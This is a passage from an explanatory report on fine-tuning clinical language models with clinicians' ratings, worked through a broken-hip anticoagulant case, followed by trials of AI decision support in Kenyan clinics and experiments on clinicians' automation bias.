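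So it makes sense to choose the standard according to the question. In the broken-hip case, pharmacy records can show whether the woman has been collecting clopidogrel, and published guidelines cover how long to wait after the last dose before an injection into the spine. The people treating her are better placed to judge whether she can bear to wait that long with a broken hip or should have a general anaesthetic tonight.

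## Training experiments that use clinicians' ratings

Developers can also fine-tune a model on the scores and preferences that clinicians give in a rating study, so that its later answers are more like the ones the clinicians approved. They have mostly tried this with invented cases or with questions from public chat services. Hospitals collect few ratings on their wards, and many of those lack information needed for training.

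### What a model can learn from

The anaesthetist's complaint about the missing clopidogrel could become training data in several forms:

| Method | What the clinician supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A corrected answer | "She stopped apixaban four days ago but still takes clopidogrel for a stent." |
| Preference training | A chosen and a rejected answer | The corrected answer and the original one |
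| Rubric reward | Criteria with points | Names clopidogrel as a current drug (5 points); says when apixaban stopped (3 points) |

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to write the corrected answer, token by token. Someone has to write that answer first, which takes much longer than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Preference training needs only a choice between two answers. In the older method, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, a review of medical summarisation, notes that this takes a lot of memory, time and computing power. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly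 on the pairs of answers. *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes a typical success. Researchers used DPO to stop a model that wrote X-ray reports from referring to earlier scans it had never received, and the reports were no less accurate afterwards.

With a rubric reward, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a judge, usually another language model, awards the points. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers about the woman with the broken hip. Two name clopidogrel and get 8 points, and the other six get 3. The average is 4.25, so the two that name clopidogrel become more likely. If all eight leave it out, they all get 3 points and the model learns nothing from the case.

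None of these methods can use a thumbs-down alone, because it marks one answer as bad without identifying a good one. Other techniques train on single ratings by making a rejected answer less probable. But the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the probability that the rejected answer loses must go to other answers, including "She takes no blood thinners."

Answers that clinicians give a thumbs-up are also doubtful training examples, because some contain errors, and a model trained to imitate those answers would learn the errors.

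Training on even a careful correction can make a model worse if the model did not cause the error. If the model never received the cardiologist's letter, training it to answer "clopidogrel" would teach it to name drugs without evidence. A suitable training answer would be one the model could have given from what it received, such as a warning that records from other hospitals are missing.

### The arithmetic of DPO

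DPO builds on the Bradley-Terry model, but here an answer's score depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began. For one pair of answers, the software tries to minimise

L = −ln σ( β × [ (ln π(y₁|x) − ln π₀(y₁|x)) − (ln π(y₂|x) − ln π₀(y₂|x)) ] ).

Here

- L is the loss, a number that is small when the model has learned the preference;
- x is everything the model receives, including the question, the instructions and the parts of the record;
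- y₁ is the chosen answer and y₂ the rejected one;
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write answer y after receiving x;
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a copy that stays as it was before training;
- ln is the natural logarithm;
- β is a positive number that the developers set, often about 0.1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference;
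- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which converts any number into a probability.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is tiny, and logarithms make it easier to handle. An answer of 25 tokens with a probability of 0.2 each has a logarithm of about −40. Suppose that the two answers about the broken-hip patient have these values:

| | ln π₀ (before training) | ln π (after some training) | Change |
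|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer, which names clopidogrel | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected answer, which omits it | −35 | −36 | −1 |

The difference between the changes is 2 − (−1) = 3. With β = 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(0.3) = −ln 0.574 ≈ 0.55. Before training, both changes were zero and the loss was −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, so the model has made some progress.

After training, the model would still usually give the dangerous answer rather than the safe one. The dangerous answer was e⁷, or about 1,100, times as probable as the safe one before training, and is now e⁴, or about 55, times as probable. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped making the error, so developers have to read what it writes.

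The loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the chosen answer had fallen from −42 to −45 and the rejected one from −35 to −41, the difference would still be 3 and the loss 0.55, although the safe answer would have become less likely. The formula has no term for harm, so a pair whose rejected answer could paralyse a patient counts as much as one whose rejected answer was merely wordy.

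### The Lausanne experiment

Lausanne University Hospital (CHUV) has gone further than most hospitals in training a large model on its own clinicians' judgements. The model, Llama-3.1 Meditron-3-CHUV, has 70 billion weights and belongs to Meditron, a family of open medical models that researchers at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, develop with partners. CHUV reports on its project page that 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 vignettes (short descriptions of realistic cases) and contributed over 12,500 evaluations of answers. The hospital used the vignettes and evaluations to train and assess the model.

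Carra's slides, *Keeping humans in the loop*, give slightly lower figures of 231 experts, 3,394 vignettes and over 10,000 evaluations. The two sets of figures may come from different dates, or one may leave out some of the data. The clinicians used MOOVE, the platform that also supplied the data for Elhassan and colleagues, and judged answers on accuracy, safety, fairness, interpretation, communication, and structure and logic.

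By the hospital's figures, each clinician contributed about 52 evaluations on average, and each vignette received between three and four. That is a lot of work for a hospital to organise, but it provides little data for each specialty, which would have 11 clinicians and about 170 vignettes if they were spread evenly.

CHUV reports that the trained model improved significantly on its base version in 11 respects, including safety, fairness, clarity and relevance to the context, and that it performed about as well as leading commercial models. Carra describes the paper as under review, and neither the project page nor the slides give the size of any improvement. The size matters because a study with this many ratings can detect differences too small to be useful. If each model received 1,000 ratings on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of about one point, a difference of 0.09 points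 would be statistically significant. Because of the halo effect, several of the 11 improvements may also reflect the same underlying one.

The hospital used the same vignettes and ratings to train and assess the model, and has not publicly explained how it separated the two uses. A convincing test would use vignettes that were not used in training. It would also include clinicians who had supplied no training data, because a model can learn the preferences of particular raters, who would then approve of its answers.

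All these results come from written cases, so they do not establish that the model helps patients. There is also no published evidence that it has entered routine care, and its memory requirements suggest that this would not be simple. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* reports that researchers ran the hospital's test of small models on a server with 72 gigabytes of graphics memory and excluded models with 70 billion weights. At the usual two bytes per weight, such a model takes up about 140 gigabytes. The hospital may have bought or rented a larger server since. The Meditron team is preparing clinical trials in countries from Switzerland to Tanzania, according to IO+'s *EPFL launches the world's first fully open medical LLMs*.

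### Four projects outside the wards

Other developers have published more about their methods. Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Open Meditron*, describe a version of Meditron for which they released the training data and code as well as the weights. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, used rubric rewards, and Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMed-R1*, trained a Chinese model on worked answers that physicians had reviewed. Hippocratic AI's Polaris, the subject of *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, talks to patients by phone about education, follow-up and administration, and does not diagnose. The projects differ in how much clinicians contributed and in who judged the results:

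| Project | What clinicians did | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Open Meditron | Four physicians checked prompts and samples of training text | Answer keys, and a language model whose verdicts the team had compared with those of 204 people |
| ClinAlign | 111 physicians chose between answers and revised rubrics | Language models applying written criteria |
| SafeMed-R1 | 160 physicians reviewed questions and worked answers | Answer keys for examinations; two senior clinicians and a pharmacist for 30 cases |
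| Polaris | 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians took part in testing | The developer's nurses, then physicians where necessary |

In Fully Open Meditron, clinicians influenced the training data mainly by correcting the instructions used to generate it, so a handful of comments can affect thousands of training examples. GPT-OSS 120B generated new examination questions, cases, and questions based on 46,469 clinical guidelines. Four physicians reviewed three sample questions and answers for each set of instructions before the team generated the rest. They corrected, for example, a rule against outdated content that could have removed treatments that are still standard where resources are scarce.

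Supervised fine-tuning on the finished collection raised the average medical test score of Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, from 47.2% to 53.8%. The team also trained Google's Gemma 3 on the collection, and the judging model rated the result above MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, in 58.6% of comparisons. These gains are respectable, but they came from the whole training method, and the physicians' reviews were a small part of it.

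ClinAlign shows more clearly what physicians' work adds. Lyu and colleagues took 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers, from public collections of chatbot conversations. Three physicians each chose the better answer to every question. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions, which means that two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. The physicians agreed with the person who had asked the question only 60% to 64% of the time, which is a reason not to train a clinical model on the general public's preferences.

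GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric for each question that reflected the majority's choice. One physician suggested corrections and a second checked them, and they repeated this until both agreed. The work took 632 hours, or 5.4 minutes per question, and cost about $15,000. The physicians can hardly have looked much up in that time, especially if it also included the three original choices, in which case each choice, correction or check took about a minute.

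The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion weights, on several versions of the rubrics. They tested it on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with physician-written scoring criteria, and on the safety and ethics part of another test:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
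| None (the original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Drafts by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics generated from 119 general principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

Training on the physician-revised rubrics raised the model's score on the hard questions by 17.7 points, of which the drafts account for 16.0. The revisions added more on HealthBench as a whole (4.1 points). Lyu and colleagues write that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the model trained on revised rubrics scored 3.6 points lower on safety and ethics than the one trained on drafts. Because the drafts already reflected the physicians' choices, the comparison measures only the value of the revisions, not that of the physicians' involvement as a whole.

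The 119 principles are general rules that the researchers and physicians derived from the rubrics, such as avoiding a definite diagnosis when the patient needs an examination in person. They worked about as well as rubrics written for each question, and physicians didn't have to do any more work to apply them to new questions. A hospital's clinicians could therefore agree on a set of principles once, rather than write a rubric for each question. However, none of the training improved medical reasoning much, and every score came from a language model.

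SafeMed-R1 had far more physician-reviewed data and showed smaller gains. Ding and colleagues kept 311,088 questions with worked answers, each approved by at least two clinicians. The review took 160 physicians two months, so each physician averaged about 65 approvals a day, including weekends. When the physicians scored answers for completeness on a scale from 0 to 2, they gave about 95% of them a 1. Training on such answers is unlikely to make a model better at avoiding omissions.

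The model scored 79.6% on Chinese medical examinations, compared with 77.7% for its base model, Qwen3-32B. In the 30 medication cases, the senior clinicians and the pharmacist rated its answers higher for safety than those of doctors in their first two years of training (median 5 against 4). Correctness did not differ significantly. The cases were reconstructions, and nobody has reported using the model in live care.

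Polaris has the most impressive figures, which its developer reports for successive versions from more than 307,000 calls:

| Version | Correct advice | Potential minor harm | Potential severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Polaris | about 80.0% | not given | not given |
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 1.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

The rate of potential severe harm rose before it fell, and 0.00% could be rounded from any rate below one call in 20,000. The developer's own nurses reviewed the calls flagged as possible errors and passed difficult ones to physicians, so the figures exclude errors that nobody flagged. The figures also do not isolate the effect of training on feedback, because a new version can differ from the last in its models, instructions and safety checks at the same time. They do support testing on this scale,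 because a review of a few hundred calls could not have measured the rate of severe errors in version 2.0.

### Why hospitals change other things first

There appears to be no published case of a hospital repeatedly fine-tuning a clinical language model on ratings from live use. Stanford, Saint-Luc and Duke instead describe changes to the data the model receives, the software around it, its instructions or the choice of model.

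One reason is that ratings are scarce. By early 2026, Stanford's clinicians were leaving about 23 usable ratings a week. At that rate, it would take almost six years to collect as many ratings as ClinAlign has questions (7,034). Each Stanford rating also contains much less information than a pair of answers with a rubric.

The models would also have changed several times by then. Mary-Anne Hartley, who leads the Meditron team, says in Netzwoche's *Wie die EPFL offene KI-Modelle für die Medizin entwickelt* (2026) that new open models appear almost weekly, so a fine-tuned model can be out of date when it is released. For this reason, her team now maintains a training recipe that it can apply to whichever model suits the purpose. A hospital could similarly keep its corrected answers and rubrics as models change, and use them to test each new model even if it never trains one on them.

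Carra's slides give several reasons for a hospital to have its own model: patient privacy, adaptation to local circumstances, control over updates, connection to the EHR and independence from a supplier. Most of these are reasons to run an open model on the hospital's own computers, which doesn't require changing the model's weights. Only adaptation requires teaching the model anything new, and the hospital can often do that by giving it instructions or local documents.

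ClinAlign offers some evidence that written guidance can improve a model without the cost of retraining it. Lyu and colleagues gave models they had not further trained a tool that selects the principles relevant to a question and turns them into a rubric, which the model then uses to revise its answer. All the models they tried improved on the hard HealthBench questions, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds of revision. Staff can also delete a new instruction the same day if it proves harmful, whereas reversing one change made by training usually means returning to an earlier version of the model and losing what else it has learned since.

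Fine-tuning makes most sense for a narrow task that has a definite right answer and that the hospital repeats thousands of times. For example, the Lausanne hospital trained its program for finding personal details on 3,010 documents in which people had marked those details, and the program easily beat the much larger general models. Training may also be worthwhile when a model keeps making the same error despite having the right documents and clear instructions.

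### What can go wrong in retraining

Medical fine-tuning can make clinicians prefer a model's answers without making those answers safer. Going by Elhassan and colleagues' scores, clinicians would prefer a medically fine-tuned Meditron version of Llama 3.3 to the original about 57% of the time, yet its answers failed on harmlessness more than twice as often as the original's. The questions differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Boisson, a student on the Meditron team, also writes in *Expanding the Meditron Protocol* (2025) that medical fine-tuning had made Meditron less safe than the Llama 3.1 model it came from.

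Rubrics do not solve this problem on their own. ClinAlign's instructions call for criteria in "positive, additive form", so an answer earns points for what it gets right but loses none for a dangerous remark that no criterion anticipates. Longer answers also have more chances to earn points. To guard against this, developers can discard pairs in which the chosen answer is dangerous, include pairs in which the shorter answer is safer, and deduct points for harmful content. They should also set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a separate test and reject any new version that exceeds it, however much clinicians like it.

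A few enthusiastic raters can also teach the model their own habits. Suppose one physician supplied 300 of a hospital's 1,000 pairs and 70 colleagues supplied ten each. If the hospital uses at most 20 pairs from each person, the physician's share drops from 30% to under 3%. Developers can also ask several clinicians to judge the same answers, as in ClinAlign, and check the trained model separately with each specialty and profession. In cardiology at Stanford, nurse practitioners left more ratings than physicians and rejected far fewer answers, so a model trained on the pooled ratings would mostly learn what satisfied the nurse practitioners.

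Training a model on one kind of text can weaken its existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Boisson found that Meditron had become poor at conversation because its training answers all followed the strict format of the MOOVE platform. He added new medical conversations and mixed them with general material, which made up roughly 30,000 of about 70,000 examples. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues checked for such losses by testing their models on general knowledge, science questions and following instructions.

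Small losses can accumulate over repeated fine-tuning. If a hospital accepts each new version as long as it scores no more than one point below the last, the model could lose ten points over ten versions without failing the test. The hospital should compare each version with the original model as well as its predecessor, and keep the old weights so that it can return to an earlier version.

Training on patient data carries another risk, because language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. A model trained on the logs of a hospital chat tool might reveal one patient's history in an answer about another. A document can't be removed from a model's weights as easily or reliably as from a search system. Training on invented vignettes, as in Lausanne, avoids most of the problem. Boisson's team could not use the original MOOVE questions for privacy reasons, so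 it had a model write 20,000 similar ones.

If real records are necessary, the hospital can remove names and other identifying details and shift all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which preserves the intervals between events, such as the two months since a stent. The Lausanne researchers did this with the records in their tests. Software for removing names makes mistakes, so it is also worth adding a few fictional patients to the training data and then trying to get the model to reveal them. If the model outputs a fictional patient's address, it may also output a real patient's.

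A model can improve on the cases it was trained on without improving on new ones. Before they turned to rubric rewards, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions and kept another 2,000 questions for testing. The model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, while its score on the test questions fluctuated without lasting improvement.

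Training and test questions are hard to separate because two vignettes by the same clinician can be nearly identical. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used software to remove training text that overlapped with seven of their tests, but they do not list HealthBench among the seven. For a hospital, the simplest safeguard is to train on reports up to a certain date and test on later ones, after removing any patient who appears in both. If the broken-hip case were used for training, the test would need a different patient with a different forgotten drug.

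## Trials and experiments on how clinicians act on the model's answers

A better-trained model helps patients only if it changes what clinicians do. Suppose the tool had mentioned the clopidogrel and the anaesthetist had changed his plan. The answer might have saved the woman from paralysis, but it would have made no difference if the nurse had already shown him the box from the handbag. Logs of the model's answers and audits of their accuracy don't show how patients would have fared without the tool.

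To find out how a model's answers affect what clinicians do, researchers need a comparison group of similar patients whose clinicians don't have the tool. Clinicians who choose to use it may be more skilled than those who avoid it, or see different patients, so researchers should decide at random who gets it. They usually randomise clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician who has learned something from the tool may apply it to patients treated without the tool. This is called cluster randomisation. It requires more patients than randomising them individually, because patients who see the same clinician tend to receive similar care.

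### Visits with and without AI Consult

Penda Health, which runs the Nairobi clinics in the Kenyan audit, worked with OpenAI on such a comparison. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave a tool called AI Consult to a random half of the clinical officers in each clinic. The analysis included 57 officers with the tool and 49 without.

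The version that the Kenyan audit covered gave advice only when an officer pressed a button. The new version, also built on GPT-4o, checks the notes whenever the officer leaves a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can leave the plan as it is. In the comparison group, the software ran without showing officers its alerts, so the team could see which ones they would have received.

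A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Korom and colleagues report the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, which together imply these approximate rates for the main study period:

| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
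|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

However, the physicians judged only the written notes, and the tool encouraged officers to write more. By the end of the study, notes by officers with the tool had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note can make the same care look better, and errors fell most in history-taking, where a missing sentence can count as an error. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), though random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

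When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour after a visit is also a doubtful measure of its quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they came for.

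Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the tool group and five in the other. Penda's reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. They thought correct use of the tool might have prevented one death in each group. The patient who died in the tool group was an infant with low blood oxygen. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

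### Getting clinicians to respond to alerts

During the first month, officers with the tool ignored most of its output. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, which it called the "left in red" rate. This rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts.

Penda's staff then watched officers at work in every clinic and found that alerts were arriving late because the software was handling so many requests at once. Engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. Some officers were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so managers coached them to write during the visit. The team also changed the model's instructions to stop it from recommending tests the clinics didn't offer. A respected colleague in each clinic promoted the tool, and officers received their own left-in-red rate and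 their ranking among their peers.

The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, to 13% afterwards. Diagnostic errors followed the same pattern. The tool used GPT-4o throughout, so much of the improvement probably came from faster alerts, better instructions and the work with staff.

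Ratings would have been a poor guide to this problem, and the officers' actions were more informative. Officers rated 12.5% of the tool's responses, a far higher share than clinicians did at Stanford or Saint-Luc, and 94.5% of the ratings were positive. About 87% were positive even in the first two weeks, when officers were leaving red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who never saw them.

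One risk of setting a target for unresolved alerts is that officers can meet it by obeying wrong alerts. Physicians found errors in 68% of the treatment plans left in red, so about a third of those alerts were for plans the physicians considered acceptable. One officer complained that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Physicians also found errors in 34% of the treatment plans that ended with a green tick, which officers could easily have taken as approval. Responding to alerts also took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

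### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

Four days after that study ended, a team led by researchers from the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust programme in Nairobi and PATH, a global health non-profit, began a trial of AI Consult in Penda's clinics. Its main outcome was what happened to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the trial, which randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial was not fully independent of Penda. Three of its authors worked there and had also written the earlier study, and two of them held stock options in the company. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but did not help design or analyse the trial.

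The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know each patient's group decided which cases were failures.

| Outcome | With the tool | Without the tool |
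|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw percentages don't favour the tool, which may be because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common in clinics that supplied many of the tool group's patients, the raw comparison would be biased against the tool. Still, an estimate that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

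The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but their best estimate of the actual effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By the usual formula, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients per group, or 16,000 with the trial's allowance for clustering, which is more than three times as many as the trial had. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

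In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to judge the documented diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when officers had the tool. The title of the University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is a fair description of these documented decisions, but the trial did not show that patients recovered better.

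The expert panel linked none of the deaths or admissions to the tool. It also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Since little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified decisions must have involved good advice that officers ignored or followed only in part.

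This trial included no incentives to respond to alerts, which may help explain why the advice had little measurable effect on patients. The comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult already, because officers could use the push-button version in 2024. Korom and colleagues found that officers with the newer tool gradually made fewer of the mistakes that set off red alerts. If officers in the comparison group had also learned from AI Consult, the two groups would have been more alike.

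### Trials in hospitals and the choice of outcome

These results can't simply be applied to hospitals, where patients are sicker and clinicians have more training. Some outcomes are easier to measure in hospitals, because more patients die or need intensive care. But many things besides a language model affect whether a patient dies. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can attribute to the model and outcomes that matter more to patients.

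*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial in two emergency departments at UC San Diego that randomised all 66 eligible senior physicians to usual practice or to feedback from a language model. The model checked whether each physician had followed SEP-1, a US quality standard for treating severe sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The main outcome was compliance with the standard, and the secondary outcomes were deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care. Compliance is closely tied to the feedback, but improving it helps patients only to the extent that following the standard does.

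ASIMOV-Pilot is an evaluation in France of MedGPT, Synapse Medicine's medical assistant. What's Up Doc's *MedGPT de l’usage à la preuve* (2026) calls it the country's first independent clinical evaluation of generative AI in real conditions. No original report of its design and results appears to have been published, so the evaluation can't yet count as evidence for or against the assistant.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

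Researchers can't ethically give clinicians wrong advice about real patients, so they use written cases or old images. Earlier experiments like this tested whether access to a good model helps clinicians. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised physicians to use GPT-4 or only conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although it did well on the cases by itself. In later trials, physicians with a model did better than those without one, but not reliably better than the model alone. Like the officers in Nairobi, these physicians seem to have rejected some good advice.

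Physicians also accept bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

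The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The score covers all six cases, so if the difference came entirely from the three with errors, it was about 28 points in those. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, which suggests that the effect would have been larger if everyone had.

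The training did not fully protect these physicians from being misled by wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

An experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* compared how accurately radiologists at three levels of experience read mammograms when given correct and wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

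| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Among radiologists who received a wrong suggestion, the most experienced were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The study used a simulated system with an artificially high error rate, and its suggestions were categories without any explanation, so the figures may not apply to language models. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern in a breast imaging simulation. More advanced trainees had less than a tenth of the odds of automation bias that less advanced trainees had, though only 20 trainees took part.

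### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Hospitals often add links to sources so that clinicians can check a model's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how physicians use such links. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

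Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the tool. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The danger was concentrated in cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong. In those cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 of 25 times when they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, but only 8 of 23 times when they thought at least one did.

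The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomise the quality of the citations. Physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. But citations can clearly fail to protect against a flawed answer. In the broken-hip case, the linked sources would have supported everything the answer said about apixaban, so an anaesthetist who opened them to check it would have become more confident in an answer that left out the clopidogrel.

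### Accepted errors produce no complaints

A clinician who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it. The number of complaints therefore depends on both how many errors the model makes and how many clinicians notice, and one can rise while the other falls.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers to physicians who would each have been right on their own, and that they report 5% of the errors they reject. With the rates that Chanda and colleagues found, the results would be:

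| | No citation seems to support the answer | A citation seems to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rejected | 920 | 348 |
| Errors accepted | 80 | 652 |
| Complaints | 46 | 17 |

If a hospital added convincing but misleading citations to the model's answers, complaints would fall by nearly two-thirds and the rating dashboard would show an improvement, even though clinicians would accept eight times as many errors. A model trained on the remaining complaints would also learn mostly from errors that clinicians can already spot.

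Some complaints will be about correct answers. In the same experiment, the physician was wrong and the model right in 171 cases, and in 61 of these the physician did not reach the right answer. In a hospital, physicians might have given the model a thumbs-down in a few of those 61 cases.

A random audit can find errors that clinicians accepted, such as the 67 harmful recommendations that Agweyu and colleagues traced into the final notes in their earlier record review. Hospitals can also give staff practice cases with known errors before the tool goes live and count how many of the errors they accept. If a new layout or citation style raises that number, the hospital has found a hazard that would not show up in ratings.

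### Is clinician review a safeguard?

Hospitals tell clinicians to check a model's answers, and the legal case for these tools often relies on the clinician's judgement. There is decent evidence that these checks work in some settings. The dermatology physicians corrected almost five errors for each right answer they abandoned, and the Nairobi trial's experts attributed no injuries to the tool.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) also reports a favourable result from a randomised trial, though its AI system reads lung tissue images and is not a language model. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's suggestion in only 32 of 5,264 readings (0.6%). But the AI was wrong in just 120 readings, so they had few chances to be misled. Twelve of those 120 readings, or one in ten, met the strict definition of harm from adopting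 a wrong suggestion. With a less accurate system, the pathologists could have made many more such errors.

Supervisors can also review a model's work before it reaches a patient. An online medical advice service tried this in a three-week randomised experiment with 926 cases, in which physicians supervised a language model that chatted with patients. Patients were slightly more satisfied with the AI-assisted conversations than with standard care (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5). Of the 298 conversations that the model handled in full, general practitioners rated 95% as good or excellent. These ratings suggest that a supervised service can work, but they don't show how many errors the supervisors caught. A service could measure this by saving each of the model's drafts and comparing it with what the patient received.

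The argument against relying on review is that clinicians miss errors even in experiments where checking answers is a large part of the task. On a ward, they have more distractions and less time, although there is little direct evidence on the effect of time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they changed a wrong judgement to a right one 29 times and a right one to a wrong one 38 times. The harmful changes occurred in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting estimates less accurate, but there was too little data to test this formally.

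How hard an answer is to check may matter more than time pressure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its answers are harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong answers. Explanations don't reliably help, because they sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

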